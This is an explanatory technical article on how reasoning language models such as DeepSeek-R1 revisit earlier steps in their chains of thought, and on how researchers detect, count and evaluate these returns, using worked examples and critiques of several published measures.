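# Returning to earlier steps in AI reasoning traces: does it help or hinder problem solving?

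## What does it mean for a model to return to an earlier step?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The trace can run to thousands of words and seldom goes straight from the question to the answer. Typically the model reaches a number, writes "wait", and redoes the calculation or tries another method.

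A return is any point where the trace goes back to an earlier step, idea or result. Some returns catch a mistake, but many repeat a check that already succeeded. In some cases, the model repeats the same sentence until it reaches its length limit. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether returning helps with hard mathematics, partly because they count returns differently.

### Why a model has to go back at all

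Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability based on all the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the end. It can't delete anything, so if it writes a wrong number in the third line, that number remains part of the text it uses to choose every later token. The model can correct the mistake only by adding more text.

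Early models rarely returned to an earlier step. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote that such models had "no mechanism to correct their own errors", so a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable. They generated a hundred attempts and had a separately trained model pick the most promising, rather than correcting errors within an attempt. Writing out the steps already helped, at least on easy problems. One of their smaller models solved 20.6% of school word problems with written working and 5.2% without it. On harder competition problems, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that models did worse when they wrote a solution first than when they answered immediately.

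A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next token. At zero (greedy decoding), it always picks the most likely token. At higher settings it sometimes picks a less likely one, and a single early difference can change the rest of the trace. The same model may therefore solve a problem on one run and fail on the next, so researchers can collect dozens of traces of one problem and compare them.

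### Where the habit comes from

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a reasoning model mostly by reinforcement learning on checkable answers: the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Starting from a base model, it trained a system named R1-Zero on groups of sixteen attempts per question. Each attempt earned a reward $r_i$ for a correct answer in the required format, and training then compared that reward with the rest of the group:

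$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, if all sixteen attempts have the right format and four have the right answer, $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each correct attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one.

Over this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a hard mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew steadily longer, and at one point its use of the word "wait" jumped. In a trace DeepSeek published as an "aha moment", the model tries to solve $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. It squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again from the original equation.

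The training method credits a successful attempt as a whole, with no separate reward for returning to an earlier step. A pointless recheck in a correct trace is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Some returns probably became more common because they worked, but the increase during training is weak evidence that any particular kind of return is useful.

R1, the model that DeepSeek released for general use, learned from thousands of example traces before its own reinforcement learning. Some of these were R1-Zero traces that people had corrected. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that this selection of examples may have shaped how R1 reasons. DeepSeek also released several distilled models, which are smaller models (students) trained to imitate the traces of a stronger one (the teacher). A student can learn its teacher's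 habit of returning to earlier steps without learning to use it well.

### The test problems

Most of the experiments use mathematics because a program can check the answer. The easiest common set is GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, which has about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Models in 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the MATH problems. MATH500 is a selection of 500 of these problems.

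AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is harder. It has fifteen questions, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. There are two versions a year, so "AIME 2024" means thirty problems. Students qualify by doing very well in an earlier contest, yet their median score is only four to six out of fifteen. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) collects 5,409 problems from the same family of American contests, at six levels of difficulty. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged 41.1% on the 197 hardest problems with checkable answers.

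The question can also be studied outside mathematics with GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the set includes only questions that two experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts answered incorrectly. On the larger set from which these questions were drawn, the non-experts had web access and spent more than half an hour on each question, but scored 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

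AIME was a serious test for the models that researchers analyzed in 2025, but it no longer is for the leading models. As of April 2026, Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a leaderboard that combines the 2024 and 2025 exams, lists scores of 73.96% for DeepSeek-R1 and 98.13% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

Most of the detailed evidence on returns nevertheless comes from R1 and other open-weight models of 2025, because anyone can download these trained models and experiment on them. R1 was also the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces anyone could read, since OpenAI had kept the traces of its earlier o1 hidden. The findings may not carry over to the systems that have since overtaken these models.

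### How a DeepSeek-R1 trace is built

Marjanović and colleagues read R1's traces and worked out a four-stage scheme. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, use it to label 400 traces, 100 from each of four kinds of task, and inspected the labels by hand.

A GSM8K problem shows all four stages. The question is how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs 2 blue bolts and "half that much" white. R1 begins with a *problem definition*, restating the question and what it has to find. It then makes a first full attempt, which Marjanović and colleagues call the *bloom*: half of 2 is 1, and 2 plus 1 is 3. Next, it goes through *reconstruction cycles*, in which it reconsiders something from the first attempt. In three cycles, it considers whether "that much" refers to the blue fiber, whether it could mean half of something else, and whether it could mean half of the total. It gets 3 again each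 time. In the *final decision*, it writes that it is now confident and gives the answer.

(A "cycle" here is a stretch of text. In *Topology of Reasoning* (2025) the word means something else, a repeated visit to the same node in a graph of the model's internal states, so "reconstruction" alone is the safer name for the stretch of text.)

R1's problem definition stayed about the same length across the four kinds of task, as did its final decision. The tasks differed mostly in how much reconstruction R1 did. The first attempt was usually the longest single part, and the reconstructions after it tended to get shorter, with occasional long ones.

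The long reconstructions are usually new approaches, in which the model sets the problem up differently and works through to an answer. Marjanović and colleagues call this a re-bloom. Many of the short ones are rumination, where the model goes over something it has already examined. In another GSM8K trace, about a computer that restarts in the middle of a download, R1 gets the right answer of 160 minutes on its first attempt. It then rechecks several times whether the download has to start again from the beginning, although the question specifies this. Other short reconstructions are abandoned attempts, where the model starts on a new idea and drops it before it leads anywhere.

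These probably don't all have the same effect on accuracy. A different method reaching the same number is decent evidence that the number is right. Repeating the same reasoning adds very little, since any mistake in it is likely to be repeated too. Marjanović and colleagues compare reconstructions to self-consistency sampling, in which a model solves a problem several times separately and the most common answer is chosen. But that technique depends on the solutions differing, and ruminating traces contain near copies, occasionally word for word. The model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to when it will stop, because R1 can say it is sure of a point and then reopen it.

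Not every reasoning model writes like this. Marjanović and colleagues later looked at two more open-weight models on MATH500. Alibaba's Qwen3 went through the same four stages, with the same "wait" and "hmm", while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote much shorter traces without the reconstructions. The comparison was preliminary and used fairly easy problems. gpt-oss-120b was not brief on AIME, where Vals AI recorded about 17,750 tokens per question for it and 9,980 for R1. But it scored 92.60% there, well above R1, so R1's visible style of going back is at least not the only way to a high score.

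### Eight people at a round table

Returning to an earlier step goes less smoothly in this MATH500 problem. Eight people sit around a round table, and three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. How many seatings are possible if rotations count as the same seating?

R1's first attempt is correct. It treats the three friends as a single block, so there are six things to arrange, the block and five other people. Because rotations don't count as different arrangements, six things can go around a table in $5! = 120$ ways. The friends can sit in $3! = 6$ orders inside their block, so there are $120 \times 6 = 720$ arrangements.

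R1 then tries another method. In the reconstruction that Marjanović and colleagues call cycle 2, it fixes Pierre in one seat to account for rotations and gets $2 \times 5! = 240$. It finds that this differs from 720 and considers which is right.

Fixing Pierre's seat is a valid method, but R1 puts Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, which covers only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. He could also be at the left or right end of the block. Each of the three positions allows 240 seatings, for a total of $3 \times 240 = 720$, so the second method would have confirmed the first if R1 had applied it correctly.

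R1 doesn't find the missing cases. In cycle 13 it ruminates, recalculating $2! \times 5! = 240$ and returning to the question of which answer is correct. In cycle 18 it starts a general formula but abandons it within about a line. In cycle 20 it fixes Pierre's seat, again places Rosa and Thomas on either side, and multiplies by an extra 2 to get 480, apparently counting the choice of left and right twice. After twenty reconstructions, the trace contains three candidate answers, counting any answer to the whole problem whether or not the model keeps it. The correct one appeared before the first "alternatively".

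The extract that Marjanović and colleagues print ends before R1 settles on an answer, so it doesn't prove that going back made R1 fail the problem. It does show how a sensible check can go wrong. Trying a second method was a good idea, and the conflict between 240 and 720 showed that one of the two calculations contained an error. R1 needed to find that error to resolve the conflict, but it kept repeating the calculation that gave 240, which could not reveal it.

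### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about whether returns help tend to run together three separate claims.

One hypothesis is that better models return to earlier steps more often. This is consistent with R1-Zero's training, during which the model's accuracy and its use of "wait" both increased. Testing the hypothesis more widely would mean giving different models the same problems and comparing how often each goes back.

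Another claim is that, for a given problem, traces with more returns are more often correct. Testing this requires comparing many traces from the same model on the same problem. Otherwise difficulty confounds the result, because hard problems lead to both more returns and more wrong answers, and the two would be correlated even if returns did no harm.

The remaining claim is that returning to earlier steps more often raises accuracy. Observing finished traces can't establish this because it is a claim about cause. Researchers have to make the model go back more often than it otherwise would, or stop it from going back, and measure how its accuracy changes.

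Each of these claims could be true without the others. Strong models might check their work more than weak ones do, even if the traces with the most returns on any single problem are those where the model can't find a working approach. Traces with more returns might reach the correct answer more often because the model goes back when it has spotted a mistake it can fix. Forcing it back at other moments would then gain nothing and might lead it to abandon a correct answer. Extra returns could also raise every model's accuracy even if the best models return least because they have fewer mistakes to fix.

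## How are returns detected and counted?

Testing any of these claims requires counting returns, which researchers have done in very different ways. Some search the trace for repeated strings of words. Others have a second language model label the parts of the trace. *Topology of Reasoning* compares the numbers that the reasoning model computes internally while it writes, rather than the wording.

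An invented example shows how far apart the results can be. Ana buys 6 packs of 12 pens and gets 5 free pens with the order. How many pens does she get? The answer is 77, and a model writes these eight lines:

1. 6 packs of 12 pens make 72 pens.
2. With the 5 free pens, that is 77.
3. Wait, maybe every pack comes with 5 free pens.
4. Then 6 times 5 is 30 free pens.
5. Adding those to 72 gives 102.
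6. Wait, the gift is for the whole order.
7. Twelve sixes are seventy-two.
8. So the answer is 77.

Most readers would say this trace goes back twice. In line 3 the model reconsiders a question it had already answered correctly, and in line 6 it drops the new reading and returns to the old one. Line 7 then repeats the multiplication from line 1 in different words.

| Measure | What it picks up | Score for the eight lines |
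|---|---|---|
| Cycle count | Repeat visits to the same kind of internal state | 2 |
| 5-gram repetition rate | Five-word strings that occur more than once | 0% |
| Normalised word entropy | Variety of words, from 0 (none) to 1 (all different) | 0.86 |
| Loop rule | One long string repeated at least 20 times | Not looping |
| Review ratio | Share of the text spent checking, restating or undoing | 75%, or 34% if line 3 starts new work |
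| Failed-step fraction | Share of steps on abandoned lines of attack | 33% |
| Candidate answers | Answers to the whole problem | 3 |

The two measures use different units and give different impressions. Someone who looked only at the 5-gram rate would conclude that the model never repeated itself, while someone who looked only at the review ratio might think it spent most of the trace going back.

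### Grouping steps by internal state

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, which reflects the token and the text before it. *Topology of Reasoning* uses these numbers to turn a trace into a path:

1. Split the trace at its line breaks and treat each line as one step.
2. Take the hidden states from a layer about 90% of the way through the model (layer 58 of 64 in the largest model) and average them over the tokens in the line.
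3. Pool the steps from all the questions in the test set and sort them into 200 clusters.
4. Replace each step with the number of its cluster, and join the clusters in the order the model visited them.

If line $i$ has $L_i$ tokens and $h_{i,t}$ is the hidden state of its $t$-th token, the average in the second step is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} h_{i,t}$$

K-means sorts the steps into clusters. It starts with 200 center points, assigns each step to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its steps, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Each cluster becomes a node of the graph.

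Suppose the path for Ana's pens is 4, 21, 15, 4, 21, 15, 4, 9. Three of these nodes are clusters the paper found in a 32-billion-parameter distilled model working on GSM8K. Node 4 contained multiplications, node 21 additions, and node 15 lines with "wait". Node 9 is made up and stands for lines that state a final answer.

A cycle occurs when the path comes back to a node after leaving it. Two neighboring steps in the same cluster don't count, because they often just repeat a sentence. The *cycle detection ratio* is the share of traces with at least one cycle. The *cycle count* applies to a single trace. If $n_v$ is the number of separate visits to node $v$, then

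$$\text{cycle count} = \max_v\,(n_v - 1)$$

Ana's trace visits node 4 three times, so its cycle count is 2. Despite its name, the cycle count is the largest number of returns to any one node, not the total number of cycles. The trace also returns once to node 21 and once to node 15, but these returns don't raise the count. A trace that returned once to each of fifty different nodes would have a cycle count of 1.

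The short program for this calculation in the paper's appendix doesn't quite match the definition. It goes through the path until it reaches a node that has already appeared, then returns that node's total number of visits minus one. This gives the right count for Ana's trace because the first node to reappear, node 4, is also the most visited. On the path 4, 21, 4, 21, 15, 21, 9, the program would return 1 because it stops at the second visit to node 4. The count should be 2, because the path visits node 21 three times.

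The program also doesn't skip neighboring duplicates, so it would report a cycle in the path 4, 4, 21, 9, where the model only did two multiplications in a row. The paper describes the program as a sketch, so the full code may handle both cases correctly. If it doesn't, the cycle detection ratio counts some traces that contain no cycle by the paper's definition.

Even with perfect code, a node may not stand for a particular step. The paper's examples for node 4 include "First leg: 10 × 30 = 300" and a line that multiplies 120 by 1.157625, which have nothing in common except multiplication. In Ana's trace, line 7 repeats line 1, but line 4 is a new calculation that also uses multiplication. The cycle count of 2 matches a reader's count of two returns by coincidence. A solution with no returns, but with three multiplications separated by other steps, would also score 2.

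The length of a trace also affects the measure. There are only 200 nodes, so once neighboring duplicates are removed, any path of more than 200 steps must visit some node twice. A trace that jumped between nodes at random would have about an even chance of a cycle by its eighteenth line, and real traces favor some nodes over others, which makes chance repeats even more likely. A model that writes more will therefore tend to show more cycles, whether or not it rechecks anything.

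*Topology of Reasoning* used 200 clusters, and also tried 50 and 100 on GSM8K. Fewer clusters produced more cycles, as expected when each cluster covers more kinds of step. The reasoning model had more cycles than the base model at all three settings, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on choosing 200. These tests don't control for trace length, though, and a longer trace has more chances to repeat a node at every setting.

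Another weakness is that the procedure splits traces at line breaks, which Marjanović and colleagues found don't consistently match units of thought in R1. If a model puts a calculation and its recheck in one paragraph, the procedure averages them into a single step and misses the return.

Clustering can also work on the text itself. Researchers collect hundreds of traces of the same problem, convert each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, and merge the sentences that express the same idea. Ideally, lines 1 and 7 of Ana's trace would end up in one group and line 4 in another, so a repeat visit to a group would be much stronger evidence of a return to the same idea than it is with hidden states pooled across many problems. The merging rule has to be strict, because if each sentence only has to resemble one other member of its group, a chain of near matches can join unrelated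 sentences. The method also needs many traces for every problem.

### Searching for repeated text

Repetition is easier to find in the words themselves. Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination with two statistics that can be computed without a second model. One is the 5-gram repetition rate, the proportion of five-word strings in a trace that are repeats. A trace of $N$ words contains $N-4$ overlapping five-word strings. Ana's trace has 56 words and therefore 52 strings, all different, so its rate is zero.

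The measure can detect real rumination. In the round-table problem, R1 wrote "2 * 120 = 240" in both cycle 2 and cycle 13, which is a repeated 5-gram if the program treats symbols as words. But the measure also counts stock phrases such as "the number of ways to", which a model may use for several unrelated calculations, and it misses rechecks that use new words, such as the one in line 7.

Their other statistic is normalised word entropy, which measures how varied the vocabulary is. If word $w$ appears $c(w)$ times in a text of $N$ words, its share is $p(w) = c(w)/N$, and

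$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{w} p(w)\log_2 p(w)}{\log_2 N}$$

The score is 1 if every word is different and 0 if the text repeats a single word. In Ana's trace, "pens" appears five times, "the" and "is" four times each, and 27 words only once, which gives 0.86. A lower score suggests more rumination, because a model repeats words when it keeps reconsidering the same point.

Dividing by $\log_2 N$ is meant to make traces of different lengths comparable, but it only partly succeeds. A 1,000-word text with a word entropy of 8 bits scores 0.80. If another 1,000 words are added that use the same vocabulary in the same proportions, the entropy stays at 8 bits but $\log_2 N$ goes up by 1, so the score drops to 0.73. The drop is the same whether the new half copies the old one or contains fresh reasoning about the same objects, because entropy ignores word order.

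Neither statistic measures how much reconstruction a trace contains. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 could spend a long time on reconstruction in a task without repeating itself at a high rate. That makes sense if much of the reconstruction consists of new approaches.

A loop is a more extreme kind of repetition and needs a stricter test. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) classed a trace as looping if any 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or word pieces) occurred at least 20 times. The looping rate is the share of traces that meet this test.

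They chose this strict rule after trying looser ones. When a 10-gram had to occur only 10 times to count as looping, the measured looping rate of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, rose from 4% to 49% at temperature zero. They read traces that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms. One had reused the expression $(33/(2\sqrt{14}))y$ throughout its algebra, as one would expect in a normal solution.

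Making the rule stricter changed the results much less. When Pipis and colleagues required 60 occurrences instead of 20, the looping rate for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 went from 76% to 72%. The 32-billion-parameter version fell further, from 37% to 22%. The paper describes the ordering of the models as unchanged, but the 32-billion-parameter version looped more than OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small distilled model, under the original rule (37% against 30%) and less under the stricter one (22% against 27%). Changing the threshold may therefore reorder models with similar rates, though large differences between models survive.

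The rule misses some loops because the repeated passage is too long and others because the wording changes. Pipis and colleagues stopped each trace at 30,000 tokens, so a passage of more than 1,500 tokens can't appear the required 20 times, even if the model repeats it word for word. In one of the traces they print, a model keeps restarting its analysis and reaching the same contradiction, phrasing it a little differently each time. They call this a semantic loop. Because the rule matches exact strings, it can miss such a loop unless the model eventually starts repeating the same wording. The looping rate therefore probably underestimates how often models get stuck.

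### Having another model label the trace

The simplest way to look for checking behavior is to count words like "wait", as DeepSeek did while training R1-Zero. This misses rechecks that aren't marked by such a word, and it counts a "wait" even when no check follows. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, used such words only to split the trace into chunks, then had a second model judge the chunks.

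Their list has several dozen phrases, including "wait", "alternatively", "let me double-check" and "another approach". A new chunk begins wherever one of them appears. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick then reads each chunk, along with the five before it and the five after it, and labels it *progress* or *review*. A progress chunk moves the solution forward and produces something that later steps rely on. A review chunk rereads, checks, restates, deletes or rewinds earlier material without moving forward. If the trace has $N$ characters, then

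$$\text{review ratio} = \frac{\text{characters in review chunks}}{N}$$

Feng and colleagues counted characters because different models divide text into tokens differently.

Ana's trace has 258 characters and two keywords, which split it into three chunks. Lines 1 and 2 are clearly progress. Lines 6 to 8 are review, since they reject the new reading and restate results from the first two lines. Lines 3 to 5 are harder to label. They seem closer to review, because they check an earlier assumption and nothing later relies on the 102 they produce. With that label, 193 of the 258 characters are review, a ratio of 75%. But these lines also try out a new idea, and if the labeling model labeled them progress, the ratio would be 34%.

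The score also depends on where the keywords appear. Without the "wait" in line 6, lines 3 to 8 would form a single chunk and get a single label. In a long trace, a recheck without a keyword can fall inside a chunk that is mostly new work, and the whole chunk then counts as progress.

To test the labels, Feng and colleagues took 30 long traces from R1 and a large Qwen3 model, with about 40 chunks each, and labeled the chunks themselves. They report 90% agreement between Maverick and the human labels. The detailed breakdown, which is by characters, adds up to slightly less:

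| | Maverick: review | Maverick: progress |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: review | 53.8% | 10.2% |
| Humans: progress | 1.2% | 34.8% |

Maverick and the human labelers agreed on 88.6% of the text. When Maverick called something review, the humans agreed about 98% of the time, but it missed about 16% of the text they had called review. The humans labeled 64% of this sample as review, and Maverick labeled 55%.

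Feng and colleagues accept this and treat the review ratio as a lower bound. That is reasonable for a single average, but comparing models requires more care. If Maverick misses more review in one model's style of writing than in another's, their ratios could differ even if both models check their work equally often. The validation covered only two of the ten models in the study. Comparing traces from the same model is safer because the style varies less.

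The failed-step fraction also comes from labels, but on a graph of the whole trace. Feng and colleagues gave each trace to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to write a diagram in Graphviz, a text format for drawing graphs. The instructions ask for one node per distinct reasoning step, plus a node for the problem statement and one for the final answer. Claude draws a link from one step to another if the second uses information from the first, and starts each new attempt from the point where it branched off. It colors successful steps blue and failed attempts pink. Then

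$$\text{failed-step fraction} = \frac{\text{number of failed nodes}}{\text{number of all nodes}}$$

If Claude made one node for each of Ana's lines and one for the problem statement, there would be nine nodes. Lines 3 to 5 are a failed attempt because the model abandons them, so the fraction of failed nodes would be 3/9, or 33%.

A "failed" step is one the model abandons, whether or not it was correct. If the model goes straight to a wrong answer, the trace has a failed-step fraction of zero, but the fraction is positive if the model abandons a correct method and finds the answer another way. Claude sees the complete trace before labeling any of it, so the labels depend on hindsight, and nobody could reliably assign them while the model was still writing.

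When a model repeatedly rechecks a correct answer, the fraction of failed nodes can fall while the review ratio rises. Suppose the model confirmed its 77 six more times, and Claude gave each check its own blue node. Three of 15 nodes would then be failed, and the fraction would drop from 33% to 20%. The same lines would raise the review ratio.

There is less evidence that the graphs are accurate than that the review labels are. Feng and colleagues report that all of Claude's diagrams compiled without an error, but that only shows that the code was valid. They also say that the graph generally matches the steps in the written trace, and print an example. Neither point shows how often a person would color the same nodes pink.

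### Finding the answers inside a trace

Another way to study returns is to list the answers a model reaches as it reasons, instead of classifying its steps. In the round-table problem, R1 reached 720, then 240, then 480. The list shows whether going back changed the answer, and no one has to decide what counts as a check.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, built an extractor to make such lists. They number the lines of a trace and give the trace and the problem to gpt-oss-120b. The model first identifies what answer the problem requires. It then records every line that gives an answer to the whole problem, or a value one trivial step away from such an answer, without judging whether the answer is correct.

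The trivial steps are necessary because competition questions often ask for the answer in a special form. For example, a problem might have an answer of the form $m\sqrt{n}$ and ask for $m+n$. If a line reaches $12\sqrt{18}$, the extractor simplifies it to $36\sqrt{2}$ and records 38. It leaves out intermediate results but records an answer again each time the model restates it.

In Ana's trace, the extractor should find 77 in line 2, 102 in line 5 and 77 again in line 8. Everything after the first candidate answer counts as reflection, so six of the eight lines are reflection.

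Kang and colleagues then use a program to check each candidate answer and sort each pair of consecutive answers into one of five types:

| Earlier answer | Next answer | Their description |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Correct | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | No separate name |
| Correct | Wrong | No separate name |

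Ana's trace changes from a correct answer to a wrong one, then to the correct one again. The second change counts as corrective, although it only repairs an error the model introduced by returning to an earlier step. Counting corrective changes can therefore make reflection look more useful than it was. Comparing the first candidate answer with the final one avoids this problem, because both are 77 and the reflection therefore gained nothing overall.

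To validate the extractor, four people checked 426 candidate answers from 100 randomly chosen traces. They judged that it had picked a line with a real candidate answer 94.1% of the time and recorded the answer in the right form 94.0% of the time. Traces in this sample had more than four answers on average, so with an error rate of 6% per answer, roughly one trace in four would contain at least one error if the errors were spread at random.

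The reviewers saw only the answers that the extractor had found, so these figures don't cover any it missed. Missing the first answer would matter most, because reflection would seem to start later than it did. Kang and colleagues repeated the extraction with another model and another set of instructions, and the first answer tended to appear at about the same point in the traces. This makes a large error less likely, though both models could have missed the same answers.

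Even with better extraction, the method would miss a model catching a mistake halfway through its first attempt, because there is no answer yet to compare. It would count no reflections in a trace with ten such corrections and one final answer.

### Linking each step to the one it revisits

None of these measures records which earlier step a model returned to. Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) made this criticism of keyword matching and of methods that only sort passages into types in *ReasoningFlow*. They instead divide a trace into short steps, sometimes only part of a sentence, and add labeled links between them.

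In one example, a model working on a physics problem calculates a frequency of 1,000 Hz and then writes "Wait, is that correct?" A keyword counter would register one "wait". The annotated graph shows that the model then starts to check its formula, considers a version that doesn't fit the problem, and finds that another version, the one it had used earlier, was fine.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) published a fuller version of *ReasoningFlow* with eight types of step and 14 types of link, several of which describe returns. *Verify* connects a step to a plan to check that step, *backtrack* connects a plan to its replacement, and *restate* marks a repetition. *Support* connects a statement to a later one that independently reaches the same result, and *attack* connects a statement to a later one that contradicts it.

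Links always run from an earlier step to a later one, because the model writes in that order. The graph therefore can't contain a cycle. If a trace returned to the same point fifty times, the graph would show fifty separate links from the original step. In Ana's trace, one might mark line 6 as attacking the assumption in line 3, line 7 as restating line 1, and line 8 as restating line 2. The new multiplication in line 4 would have no such link, so this method avoids the cycle count's false repeat.

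People can apply the labels consistently. Two of the paper's authors independently annotated each of 31 traces, and Lee and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.89 for the types of step and 0.92 for the links. But the annotators worked from a fixed division into steps, so these numbers don't include disagreements over where steps begin and end.

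Annotating by hand is slow, so most of the data comes from Google's Gemini models, which labeled 1,260 traces containing about 248,000 steps. Measured against the hand-made annotations, the best model had an F1 score of 0.87 for steps but only 0.65 for links. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the model misses a link and when it adds a false one. When Lee and colleagues corrected 30 of the automatic annotations and compared them with the originals, the score for links was 0.87. That is probably too high, because a person who starts from a completed annotation may leave in doubtful links that they wouldn't have drawn themselves.

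With these labels, Lee and colleagues could separate checks in the middle of a solution from checks of a complete answer. Reasoning models averaged 19.1 mid-solution checks per trace and 6.1 checks of a complete answer. The exact numbers depend on the imperfect automatic links, but the gap is wide, which suggests that a study starting at the first candidate answer leaves out most of the models' checking.

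### Reasoning that isn't written down

All of these measures depend on what the model wrote, which may leave out some of its reasoning. A model does a lot of computation to produce each token, and it can reconsider a result without writing about it. It can also write "let me check" and then repeat the old answer without checking it. Feng and colleagues say that their analysis assumes the trace reflects the model's reasoning, and they leave testing that assumption to future work.

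Lee and colleagues found that the links in their graphs didn't match a measure of how strongly one step influences another inside the model. So when a model writes that it is checking line 1, line 1 may have had little effect on what it wrote there.

*Topology of Reasoning* can miss returns that a model doesn't write down, even though it uses hidden states, which come from inside the model. It averages these states over each written line and assigns the line to a single node. If a model silently rechecked its multiplication while writing an addition, the path would show one visit to the addition node and no return.

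## Do larger and more accurate models return more often?

*Topology of Reasoning* provides the main evidence that larger and more accurate models return more often. It found more cycles in larger models, on harder problems, and in reasoning models than in their base models. The most accurate model in the study also had the highest cycle count. But the study compared only four model sizes and didn't control for trace length. A comparison of 48 models in November 2026 found that the more capable ones wrote traces with a simpler structure, although it didn't count returns.

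### Cycles in the distilled R1 models

*Topology of Reasoning* used four of DeepSeek's distilled models, which have 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, usually counted to measure a model's size). DeepSeek made each one by training one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's traces. The original Qwen2.5 model is a good comparison because it has the same size and design but wasn't trained on those traces. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024.

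The distilled model with 32 billion parameters (32B) averaged about five cycles per trace, meaning that a trace returned to its most visited node about five times. Its base model averaged fewer. Cycles were more common on MATH500 than on GSM8K, and more common still on AIME.

On AIME, the cycle detection ratio, the share of traces with at least one cycle, was highest for the 14B model, at 100%. Cycle count and accuracy were both highest for the 32B model.

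*Topology of Reasoning* attributes the 14B result to language mixing, where a model switches between languages in the middle of a trace. Switching could create cycles even when the model doesn't return to an earlier step. The clusters depend on how the lines' hidden states differ, and language may account for some of that difference. If a model's lines in Chinese shared a few nodes, each switch back to Chinese could count as a repeat visit.

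The 14B result may not need a special explanation, though. AIME 2024 has thirty problems, so if each model wrote one trace per problem, a single trace without a cycle would lower the ratio from 100% to 97%. *大規模な深層学習モデルの解釈性向上のための研究開発*, a project summary in Japanese by the paper's lead author, Gouki Minegishi, also describes the ratio on AIME as reaching almost 100%. Once nearly every trace has a cycle, the ratio can't show which model returns most, so the cycle count is more informative.

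The 32B model also had the largest *diameter*, a measure of how widely a trace explores. For every pair of nodes where the path leads from one to the other, the procedure finds the shortest route along the links and adds up the distances between the cluster centers on the way. If $d(u,v)$ is the length of the shortest route from $u$ to $v$, then

$$\text{diameter} = \max_{u,v}\, d(u,v)$$

The invented trace about Ana's pens has the path 4, 21, 15, 4, 21, 15, 4, 9. If each link had length 1, the longest of the shortest routes would run from 21 through 15 and 4 to 9, so the diameter would be 3. A path through eight different nodes would have a diameter of 7. A repeat visit uses a step without reaching a new node, so among traces of equal length, those with more cycles should tend to have smaller diameters.

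The 32B model was highest on both measures, so probably either its traces were longer or its hidden states were further apart. It is quite possible that they were further apart, because the distance between two hidden states depends on how many numbers each contains and how large those numbers are. Both can differ between models, and the definition of diameter doesn't adjust for either.

The remaining measure is the *small-world index*, which was about six times as high for the 32B distilled model as for its base model. The term comes from research on networks such as friendships, where a person's friends often know each other and a short chain of acquaintances connects almost any two people. If $C$ measures how often two neighbors of a node also link to each other, and $L$ is the average length of the shortest routes, then

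$$\text{small-world index} = \frac{C / C_{\text{rand}}}{L / L_{\text{rand}}}$$

where $C_{\text{rand}}$ and $L_{\text{rand}}$ are the values expected in a comparable random network. For $C$ to be above zero, the graph needs a triangle of linked nodes, and a path that never revisits a node doesn't have one. The index therefore depends on the same repeat visits as the cycle count, so it isn't independent evidence.

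*Topology of Reasoning* interprets cycles as a sign that the model goes back to refine its earlier work. Its conference poster illustrates this with a question about Joy, who reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and wants to know how many hours 120 pages will take. The base model correctly works out that Joy reads 0.4 pages a minute, but miscalculates 120 divided by 0.4 as 360 minutes instead of 300 and answers 6 hours. The reasoning model makes the same mistake, then writes "Wait, let me verify the calculations", gets 300 the second time and answers 5 hours.

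The return here was clearly useful, but the cycle count couldn't show that. If the lines of division all fell in one cluster, the path would leave that node at the "wait" and come back to it once, giving a cycle count of 1. The count would also be 1 if the model had got 360 again.

### The limits of comparing four models

Four models are too few to establish a trend. If size had no effect on cycles, the largest of the four would still have the highest count a quarter of the time. The poster describes cycles as increasing with size from 1.5B to 32B. Four models would fall in that order by chance one time in 24, so this is only weak evidence of a trend within this family.

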